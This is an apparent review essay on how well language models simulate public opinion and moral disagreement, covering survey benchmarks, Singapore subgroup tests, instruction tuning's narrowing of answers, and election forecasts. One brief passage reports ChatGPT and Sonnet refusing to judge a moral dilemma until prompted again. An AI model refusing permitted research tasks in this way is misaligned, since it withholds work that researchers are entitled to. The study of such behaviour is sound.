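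Naming the country helped GPT-5 far more than it had helped GPT-3.5 in the case of China:

| Country | Model | No country named | Told to answer as a member of the country | Same, in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | GPT-3.5 | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.809 |
| China | GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Germany | GPT-3.5 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Germany | GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

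Across all the models and ten countries, using the local language improved the match in over 82% of cases. This seems to contradict Durmus and colleagues, but they tested a single model and used its answer probabilities rather than stated percentages, so it's hard to say whether the models or the method explains the difference. For GPT-5, using the local language barely improved the match once the prompt named the country.

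High alignment scores can mislead, though. Suppose that people's answers to a question with four options split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A guess of 25% for each option would score 0.83. This helps explain an odd result in *Speak vs. Know*. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 countries and regions for one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, even though the model's training text included almost no Mongolian. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so they resemble any fairly even set of percentages. Liu and colleagues found that the percentages models state tend to be slightly too even, whereas the probabilities behind a model's own answers are far too concentrated on one option.

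The same paper also retested the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagreed most. GPT-4.1 answered as a typical member of each of 26 countries, and its total variation distance from the real answers averaged about 0.48. Recent models can thus roughly estimate how opinion divides in some countries, especially when asked for percentages, but their simulated citizens remain a poor substitute for real ones on the questions where countries differ most. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns that many favourable results come from tests on a narrow range of people. The low scores for Egypt and Myanmar suggest that models may be least reliable where a cheap alternative to surveys would be most useful.

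### Groups within Singapore

Singapore is a useful test because it has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities and several major religions. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's error for the country as a whole, relative to the spread of real answers, was about twice as large on immigration as on moral questions. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real respondents averaged 0.52 on whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees, while the simulated average was 1.76 when the model answered the questions in separate prompts. On whether immigrants fill important jobs, the real average was 1.24 and the simulated average was 2.00, so practically every simulated Singaporean agreed. The model may have drawn on standard arguments about immigration in general and taken little account of Singaporeans' views.

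Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the same World Values Survey data to test models on groups within the country. They divided respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and asked models to name each group's most common answer to 214 questions. On 48 groups that combined two traits, such as Indian Muslims or Malays aged 35 to 44, GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer, so those questions required no knowledge of the groups.

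Seven smaller open models were more accurate on average for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Their accuracy was 49% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, but 38% for Malay Singaporeans aged 35 to 44. Age mattered as well as ethnicity, since accuracy for Chinese Singaporeans aged 45 to 54 was 43%. GPT-4.1's accuracy also varied, and was on average 19% lower for the worst group in each set of groups than for the best.

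Small samples may account for some of this. The survey included only 41 Malays aged 35 to 44, so their most common answer could easily have been different in another sample, and a model can't be expected to predict chance differences. But the survey included 298 Chinese people aged 45 to 54, so sample size can't explain the result for them. Fine-tuning the open models on survey answers raised their accuracy for every combination of ethnicity and religion, though often by less for groups whose accuracy had been among the lowest, such as Malays aged 55 to 64.

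## Can models reproduce how people divide on moral questions?

A model can correctly name a group's most common answer, as in the tests on Singapore's communities, without showing how many members disagree. On moral questions, the minority may be nearly as large as the majority. Language models usually rank acts from worst to best much as people do, but they tend to present a narrow majority as near-unanimous.

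### What an average leaves out

Suppose a survey asks people whether five acts are wrong, and a simulation produces the last column of figures. All the numbers are invented.

| Act | Real people who call it wrong | Simulated people who call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a charity | 97% | 100% |
| Cheating on a spouse | 80% | 98% |
| Helping a terminally ill parent to die | 55% | 92% |
| Eating meat | 30% | 10% |
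| Working on a Sunday | 5% | 0% |

The simulation ranks the acts in the right order, and its figures correlate with the real ones at 0.92. But on the third act, 45% of real people reject the majority view, compared with 8% of simulated people. The correlation is high because the list includes acts on which almost everyone agrees. Adding more such acts would raise the correlation further without making the simulation more accurate on the third act.

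Average ratings hide divisions in the same way. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), an average of 5.5 could mean that everyone chose 5 or 6, or that half chose 1 and half chose 10.

Researchers also ask models different kinds of questions. Some ask "Is this wrong?", which elicits the model's own verdict and depends partly on how its developer trained it to behave. Others ask for a prediction, either directly ("What would most Nigerians say?") or less directly, by telling the model to answer as a particular Nigerian. The verdict and the prediction can differ greatly, as they did when Durmus and colleagues had a model answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults.

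In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet sometimes refused to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers had to send a follow-up telling them to choose. Silicon sampling needs models to predict people's answers, so studies of models' own verdicts bear on it only indirectly.

### Ranking acts from worst to best

The best-known positive result is about averages. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared people's average moral ratings of 464 scenarios with ratings from GPT-3.5, which was first given 16 other scenarios as examples. The 464 scenarios came from five published papers and included stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The correlation was 0.95. For one of the five papers, whose participants could be separated by gender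 and age, it was above 0.93 for every group.

Much of this correlation comes from telling rescues apart from thefts, because the scenarios ranged from very immoral to very moral. Dillion and colleagues suggested that such judgments depend heavily on features a model can easily detect, such as whether the act was intentional and had a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. It judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did and, unlike them, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team.

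Dillion and colleagues also warned that one model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's judgments to the most common one. Even so, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that others thought the result showed strong potential for replacing human participants, at least in structured tasks.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) reused one of the five sets, which contains 116 short descriptions of someone breaking a moral rule or a social norm. He asked 21 models to give their own ratings of how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared these with the average ratings from a representative sample of Americans. He sorted the descriptions using moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority,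 sanctity and liberty.

The models again ranked the acts roughly as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. According to the theory, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the foundations more evenly, so the models leaned liberal. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis calls his results preliminary, partly because he had only one human sample to compare the models with.

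### Everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models reproduce moral disagreement, using posts from a popular Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model to judge a dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the percentages of human and model judgments that called the behaviour acceptable.

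The gap averaged about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 28 for the best of Anthropic's. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced it to 22. All the models did well when at least 90% of people agreed. When people divided almost evenly, the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool, because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

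These gaps are large. The researchers chose almost equal numbers of dilemmas from each of five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A rule that predicted a 50–50 split on every dilemma would therefore have been off by about 5 points in the lowest band, 45 in the highest and 25 overall, which is about the same as the overall error of OpenAI's models. The models' errors are largest on the dilemmas that divide people most, where the rule's are smallest, so a pollster interested in contested questions would do better with the rule.

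In the main test, the prompt told the model to act as an impartial moral evaluator, so the task was to give a verdict rather than predict one. A second version was closer to a prediction task because it told the model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender. A third added an estimate of the user's politics, based on where else the user had posted. Neither persona version matched people better than OpenAI's models did without personas.

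Some of the gap may come from the method. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to stop models from recognising them, so people and models judged different versions of each story. People who comment on Reddit also aren't a random sample of any public. But neither problem explains why the models' verdicts varied so little.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues used a program to identify the values each explanation appealed to, and grouped them into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared in both lists, but they made up a larger share of the models' mentions. Autonomy, for example, made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

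The researchers then gave the models a different set of values to apply each time, drawn at random according to how often people had cited each value on that topic. This cut the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The 50–50 rule would also have had a gap of about 5 points on those dilemmas, but it would have done far worse overall. Models can produce more varied verdicts with this method, but it needs a large collection of real people's reasons, which here came from the same dataset as the test.

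### Dilemmas about sacrifice and harm

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put the same kind of choice to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in some respects. The models' preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's. If 80% of people would save the larger group, for example, a model might save it almost every time.

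*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the test to 52 models. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters came fairly close to human judgments, but updating a model did not always bring it closer. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the match improves with model size as a power law, so each doubling in size brings a similar proportional improvement.

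This seems to conflict with Kirgis's finding that larger models are further from the human average. The results may differ because the questions did. Most people agree on saving more lives, whereas Kirgis found the widest gaps on loyalty, a value on which American liberals and conservatives differ. Larger models could be getting better at reflecting shared values while moving towards one side on disputed ones.

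But the Moral Machine results may not be reliable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers depended heavily on details as small as whether the prompt called the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments are untenable.

Models also differ from people on more general moral principles. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), most models strongly rejected harming some people to benefit others and strongly endorsed helping everyone impartially. That combination matched neither the sample of ordinary people nor any particular moral theory. Here too, larger models were closer to people. Like the Moral Machine tests, this benchmark measured the models' own verdicts.

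In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) identified two biases that could distort a simulated poll. They had models either advise on people's decisions or act as the person deciding, so the study covers both verdicts and a loose form of prediction. The first experiment compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas, including one on medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good.

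The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, both in the moral dilemmas and in the conflicts over the common good. In those conflicts, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

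The second bias was towards answering "no". To detect it, the researchers asked two opposite questions about each choice, such as whether to leave a phone call to help a roommate and whether to stay on the call. Someone who answers "no" to both has contradicted themselves. In dilemmas adapted from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

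A 30-point shift could easily turn a simulated majority for a policy into a majority against it. The question "Should the law allow assisted dying?" would be especially prone to this shift in a country that forbids it, because supporters have to both answer "yes" and favour a change. A pollster could check for this by also asking whether the law should forbid assisted dying.

The biases seem to come from training models as chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment with three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the version without chatbot training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version researchers trained on data from psychology experiments.

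### Abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty and homosexuality

There is little direct evidence on whether models can reproduce how a public divides on these issues. Many studies use the relevant survey questions but compare only averages, which can be the same for a country where everyone is lukewarm about abortion and one split between strong supporters and strong opponents. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) covers all four issues, using the World Values Survey and a Pew survey, but checks whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with countries' overall scores. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also averages Pew's answers by country and topic.

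Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, came closer to testing divisions. They asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to predict what percentage of people in each of 40 countries gave each answer to World Values Survey questions, including how justifiable abortion and homosexuality are. But they then turned each set of percentages into an average and combined the averages into two coordinates on a map of cultural values. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, though several years behind. This is a good result for averages, but it doesn't show whether the predicted percentages were right.

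Predictions of averages can also be badly wrong. Zewail and three colleagues asked several models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values, and compared the predictions with answers from 90,802 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages didn't remove the problem. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o, and the participants answered online, so they may have been more educated than the average person in their country.

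*Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares divisions of opinion on abortion, but only for PaLM, an older Google model, and with the ten-point scale reduced to "justifiable" and "not justifiable". PaLM leaned towards "not justifiable", and its answers were closer to the American split than to the Dutch or Nigerian one.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Singapore study by Lam and colleagues. It tested prediction, because GPT-5.4 answered in the role of real respondents. The table gives their results on the 1-to-10 scale when the model received the whole questionnaire at once.

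| How justifiable is it? | Real average | Simulated average | Real standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Abortion | 3.22 | 3.41 | 2.70 | 0.89 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.33 | 2.99 | 0.69 |

The simulated average for euthanasia is almost exactly right, but the simulated answers vary only a third as much as real ones. The simulation does worse on the death penalty. Real Singaporeans' answers varied even more than if they had been spread evenly over all ten points, which would give a standard deviation of 2.87. The simulated answers had a standard deviation of 0.69, so at least nine in ten must have been between 4 and 7. Anyone relying on the simulation would think Singaporeans have no strong views on the death penalty, when many of them firmly support or reject it.

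On homosexuality, by contrast, the model's average was the furthest off, but the variation in its answers was the most realistic. When the model answered the questions in separate prompts, the average was even further off, at 5.05. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treats homosexuality as Singapore's only active moral dispute. Another possible reason is that the personas included age and religion, which may predict views on homosexuality better than views on the death penalty.

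The simulation also linked some moral opinions too closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between views on casual sex and views on sex before marriage was 0.40 among real people and 0.88 among simulated ones. Most pairs of moral questions were much less distorted, but such errors can make a public look divided into consistent moral camps.

Asking GPT-5.4 for percentages instead of individual answers might restore some of the missing variation, as it did for GPT-4o-mini on American policy questions. Daryani and colleagues collected predicted percentages for abortion and homosexuality. Comparing these with the real percentages for each question would be a much better test than any of those above.

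## Why do models do worse where people disagree?

Companies train language models to give the answers that people rate most highly. This training tends to help a simulation when nearly everyone answers a survey question the same way, but it tends to hurt when people are divided, because the model settles on one answer while the public is spread over several. The damage is greatest when the model answers as one person at a time, and smaller when it states what percentage of people would choose each answer. Larger models make smaller errors, but progress has been slow.

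### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It converts 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, into a single multiple-choice test. Participants gave opinions, described themselves, said what they would do in a given situation, or answered factual questions. The researchers tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about particular groups.

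The score compares a model's error with that of a guess that every answer is equally popular:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal split's distance from people)

Both distances are total variation distances. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an equal split scores 0. The invented simulation of opinion on assisted dying, which was off by 0.18, would score about 29, because a guess of one third for each answer would be off by 0.253. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the equal split's average distance over the whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero on any question where people split equally.

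The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80, which means it removed about 41% of the equal split's error. Most of the others scored below 20. Ten scored below 0, so a user would have done better to assume that all answers were equally popular. Claude's results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | What people answered | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|---|
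| OpinionQA | American opinion surveys | 67.2 |
| Afrobarometer | Surveys in African countries | 47.8 |
| European Social Survey | Surveys in European countries | 44.5 |
| Latinobarómetro | Surveys in Latin American countries | 19.6 |
| Choices13k | Choices involving risk | 5.5 |
| Jester | How funny a joke is | −19.2 |
| Moral Machine | Whom a self-driving car should hit | −38.2 |

The Moral Machine result may reflect the overconfidence that Takemoto found on the same kind of dilemma. But Claude scored 70.7 on another set of moral dilemmas in the benchmark, so an average score across moral questions would not be very informative.

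Scores fell when the models predicted the answers of a particular group instead of a whole population. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups, 1.5 for age groups, and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

### What assistant training does to disagreement

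Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people divide equally among the options. They then compared 13 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version of it.

Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Most questions people would call controversial are more evenly divided.

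The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but this was calculated from averages for bands of questions, so individual questions may depart from the pattern. Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers read the base models' answers from their internal probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. A weak base model may spread its probabilities almost evenly, and will then do well on evenly divided questions even if it contains no information about them.

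There is still good reason to expect tuning to reduce spread. In the first stage of training, a model does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. If 55% of the relevant texts favour a policy and 45% oppose it, the best probability for "favour" is 55%. In a later stage, people or other programs rate the model's answers. The developer then adjusts the model towards higher ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. For the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

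new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose raters prefer "favour" by enough that training multiplies its odds by 10. A probability of 55% then rises to 92%, and one of 95% rises to 99.5%. The training therefore adds an error of 37 points on the question that divides people, but less than 5 points on the one where they nearly agree. If the raters prefer "oppose" by the same amount, the 55% falls to 11%, and a majority for "favour" becomes a majority for "oppose".

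Hu and colleagues call this kind of training mode-seeking, because it doesn't penalise a model for leaving out an answer that many people give. In their statistical analysis, the narrower range of predictions lowered the tuned models' performance by 1.74 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably including better understanding of the task, raised it by 6.46 points. Tuning therefore improved performance overall, but worsened it on the most divisive questions.

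*Emulate or Estimate?* makes a cleaner comparison, because it tested the base and tuned versions of three models on both tasks, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. When the models answered as individuals, the total variation distance from real answers was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the tuned ones. The tuned version did better in two of the three pairs when the models stated percentages. The tuned models also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

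Making the tuned models' output more random didn't restore the lost variety. The paper suggests that a tuned model always plays a helpful assistant, so a simulated Republican is an assistant's impression of one. A simpler explanation, also discussed in the paper, is that tuning just makes output less varied.

However, base models aren't an easy solution. They beat an equal split on this measure in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Companies also don't release the base versions of their most advanced models, so researchers can't check whether those would do better.

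### Three ways to get percentages from a model

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. A quicker method is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, such as A, B and C. These are roughly the shares that an unlimited number of runs would produce. The researcher can also ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer.

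*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared all three, using two sets of opinion questions and a new survey about interest in 235 books. The model wrote a string of 30 answers at once, such as ABBBAABD..., instead of being asked each question repeatedly. The table shows the average total variation distance from real groups' answers.

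| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Probabilities of answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The letter probabilities were less accurate than assuming that all answers were equally popular, which would have been off by 0.363. Strings of answers were 9% to 44% further from the truth than stated percentages were. Part of that gap comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 random draws from the real percentages would be off by 0.115 on average.

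Lack of knowledge can't explain the whole problem. Meister and colleagues told a model a coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate the coin. The probabilities it assigned to H and T were far from that chance. The model came much closer when it wrote out a string of flips or gave the percentages directly.

Meister and colleagues leave open why models describe a distribution better than they sample from it. One likely reason is that "What percentage of Democrats favour this?" has a single correct answer, and tuning improves models on such questions. To answer as a random Democrat, a model has to spread probability across several answers, but tuning concentrates it on fewer. If this is right, the same tuning could make models better at stating percentages and worse at simulating individuals.

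Researchers can also flatten the letter probabilities with a correction. This cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469. They can also use an ordinary random number generator to draw individual answers from the stated percentages. That restores the spread on each question but loses the links between one person's answers, as in Kumagae and Kaneko's test.

The stated percentages are still only estimates. When Meister and colleagues asked people to guess how various groups had answered, the guesses were off by 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same datasets. Because the model was only slightly more accurate, a pollster who wouldn't publish people's guesses about Republicans should also hesitate to publish the model's.

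### Have newer models fixed the early problems?

Bisbee and colleagues gave the best-known early warning that models' answers vary less than people's. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and had a 2023 version of ChatGPT rate its feelings towards various groups as each persona, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The survey's respondents had rated 11 of these groups, including the two main parties, Muslims and Christians. ChatGPT's average ratings put the groups in nearly the same order as the respondents' averages did.

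ChatGPT's answers varied too little and also made the parties look more hostile to each other than they are. Bisbee and colleagues show how this could mislead someone planning a survey to test whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. Based on the real data, the survey would need 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change, but a planner using ChatGPT's answers would calculate that 16 were enough.

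They also found that the results depended on the prompt and the date. When they left out a persona's politics, the errors grew sharply for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, gay people and Muslims. When they reran the same prompt in July 2023, after an update to the model, ratings that had been 0 in April were typically about 19, and ratings that had been 100 were about 94. OpenAI planned to withdraw the older version that September, which would make the April run impossible to repeat.

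Newer models' answers still vary too little and link some opinions too closely, as GPT-5.4's did in the Singapore study. There is less evidence on whether updates to recent models change results as much as the 2023 update did.

### Order, labels and other settings

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models' choices depended heavily on the order and labels of the answer options. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order, the choices moved towards an equal split. Such a model will seem to represent the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread.

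All three ways of getting percentages have some of these problems. According to *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, letter probabilities can shift with small changes in wording or layout, and repeated answers depend on the prompt and the randomness setting. Stated percentages are often inaccurate. Free-text replies, as in *Emulate or Estimate?*, remove the effect of answer order, but the model that sorts them may make mistakes.

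Researchers must also choose the model, the details in each persona and even the order of those details. Across Cummins's 66 configurations of a single study, the match with human data ranged from weak to strong depending on these choices. Someone who tries many settings and reports only the best can make almost any method look good. To prevent this, researchers could choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another. No setting is best for every purpose. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that such changes can worsen the match with the overall distribution.

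*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes some cheap checks to run before paying for a large human survey. It tries the checks on ratings of how much harm a claim could do to particular groups, which fact-checkers consider when deciding what to check. One check is for logical consistency. If a model rates the same claim while answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person, the average person's rating should fall between the other two. The other check is whether differences between groups appear where experts expect them and nowhere else.

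Neumann and colleagues applied the checks to nine models, using simple personas, examples in the prompt and extra training. No combination passed both checks. An earlier version of the paper shows how older models failed. The researchers expected men and women to differ on claims about abortion but not on statements such as "A circle is round". GPT-3.5 produced differences on both kinds of statement, and GPT-4 produced none on either. Mistral-Large failed the consistency check on all four divisive topics, which included immigration and abortion.

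The earlier version also tested whether updating a model changed its results. Between June and November 2023, the difference between GPT-3.5's simulated men and women on abortion shrank from 2.09 to 1.09 points on the rating scale. A researcher using the model to track opinion over those months could have wrongly concluded that men's and women's views were converging.

A model could pass all of these checks and still be wrong about the public. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues showed this by running a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves with people and with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Their German research centre summarises the results in *Consistently Wrong*, a post on its blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). Generating all the simulated respondents from a single prompt gave a consistency score of 0.59 between waves. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding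 it raised the score to 0.86, close to the human samples' 0.87. Yet agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every version of the simulation. Meat substitutes aren't a moral controversy, but relying on consistency to judge accuracy would be a mistake on any topic.

### Will larger models close the gap?

In SimBench, larger models generally scored higher, but each further gain required multiplying the model's size. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. It raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99 but lowered Claude's from 40.80 to 39.46. Verasight's system did benefit from reasoning, perhaps because its model considered one detailed persona at a time.

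General knowledge seems to matter most. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam that tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The correlation with a test of advanced mathematics was only 0.48. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight models, but they suggest that getting better at mathematics won't necessarily make models better at simulating voters.

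The most encouraging evidence comes from *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), which tested 85 models that differed in size and computing power but were trained on the same collection of web text. The models predicted how people in 17 countries and territories had answered the World Values Survey. Errors fell steadily as computing power increased a hundredfold, and computing power explained 85% of the variation in error.

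They then tested 35 larger models that had learned from different data. General ability explained 60% of the variation in accuracy for Canada, but only 6% for Pakistan and 8% for Myanmar. The link between ability and accuracy was stronger for places whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text. General improvements in AI may therefore increase accuracy least for the populations that models already represent worst.

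Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with about 83 times more computing power. This assumes that the error, which was 0.48 on their scale for the best model, falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase. But their scaling-law formula describes a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. If their slope figure refers to that formula, 83 times more computing power would reduce the error only to about 0.16. They advise treating such predictions as rough guides. They also tested only base models, so their results don't show whether scale would offset the loss of spread from instruction tuning.

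Results for the newest models are less encouraging. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. They tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, mostly by asking for percentages. The smaller open models were as accurate as a sample of 6 to 8 people, GPT-6-astra as a sample of 21, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best, as a sample of 23. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people would typically be off by about 10 points. Using another population's real answers to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10 people, which was better than any of the open models.

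These averages hide large differences between questions. The best model did better than 23 people on three quarters of the questions, but the tenth it predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error. In the survey programmes covering Africa and Latin America, the model was only as accurate as 13 to 17 people. Using a panel of 16 personas instead of the model's stated percentages didn't consistently help.

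Combining models didn't solve the problem either. If their errors had been unrelated, all 16 together would have been as informative as asking 207 people. They were only as informative as asking 25, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and so lack the same information. Pollsters therefore can't treat agreement among several models as confirmation.

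## Can models predict opinion on new questions and later events?

A poll is most useful when nobody knows the answer yet, either because the question is new or because something has just happened. Language models can predict some of these answers. They are better at ranking options, such as which of several messages will change opinions most, than at estimating the size of an effect or the percentage on each side. Simulated voters predicted the 2026 US Senate elections less accurately than ordinary polls did.

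### When a match is only memory

Suppose a model estimates that 55% of Americans favour the death penalty, and a 2022 survey found about the same. The model may have worked this out from what it learned about different kinds of Americans, but its training text may also have included a news story about that survey or similar ones. Since either could produce the same figure, a match on an old question doesn't show that the model could predict opinion on a new one.

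In an early study of simulated voting by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3's simulated vote was furthest off for 2020, the only one of the three elections that took place after its training text ended. Memorization would produce this pattern, but three elections are too few to show that it did.

One safeguard is to ask a question that no pollster has asked before. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, models did badly on new and less partisan questions, such as one about zoning. New wording isn't always enough, though, because the subject may still be familiar.

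Researchers can also test models on surveys that began after the models' training text ended. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes how Kozlowski and colleagues asked GPT-3 about COVID-19 policies. The model's training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic, yet it reproduced the real differences between Democrats and Republicans in 84% of cases. A model can therefore extend familiar party positions to an issue it has never encountered. This is harder than repeating a poll but easier than predicting what percentage of the country will support a lockdown.

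Testing a model on results published after its training cutoff doesn't guarantee that it hasn't seen them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) started with 100 candidate records of planned research and found only 39 papers with late enough results and detailed enough plans. Some of those results may still have reached a model's training data, so the study looked more closely at papers where many forecasts matched the results almost exactly. Checking dates also helps less when pollsters repeat a question every year, because last year's result is usually a good guess at this year's.

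The strictest safeguard is to register the predictions publicly before the survey begins, so the model can't have been trained on the results. Registration also stops researchers from trying many set-ups and reporting only the best, the danger that Cummins documented.

### Election tests

For its Senate test, Verasight froze its forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 vote. For each of 14 competitive races, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million trait combinations, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

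The main measure was the error in the two-party margin, which is the Democrat's share of the two-party vote minus the Republican's. If a poll shows 52 to 48 and the result is 49 to 51, the margin moves from +4 to −2, so the poll has missed by 6 points even though each share is off by only 3. The root-mean-square error combines the misses e from all 14 races:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + e₁₄²) / 14)

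Root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight because it squares each miss. Misses of 2, 2 and 11 points average 5, but their root-mean-square error is 6.6. The table compares the simulation with polling averages from the same day. The third row, calculated from the first two, shows the error that would remain after correcting every race for the average lean.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
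|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error without that lean, in points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

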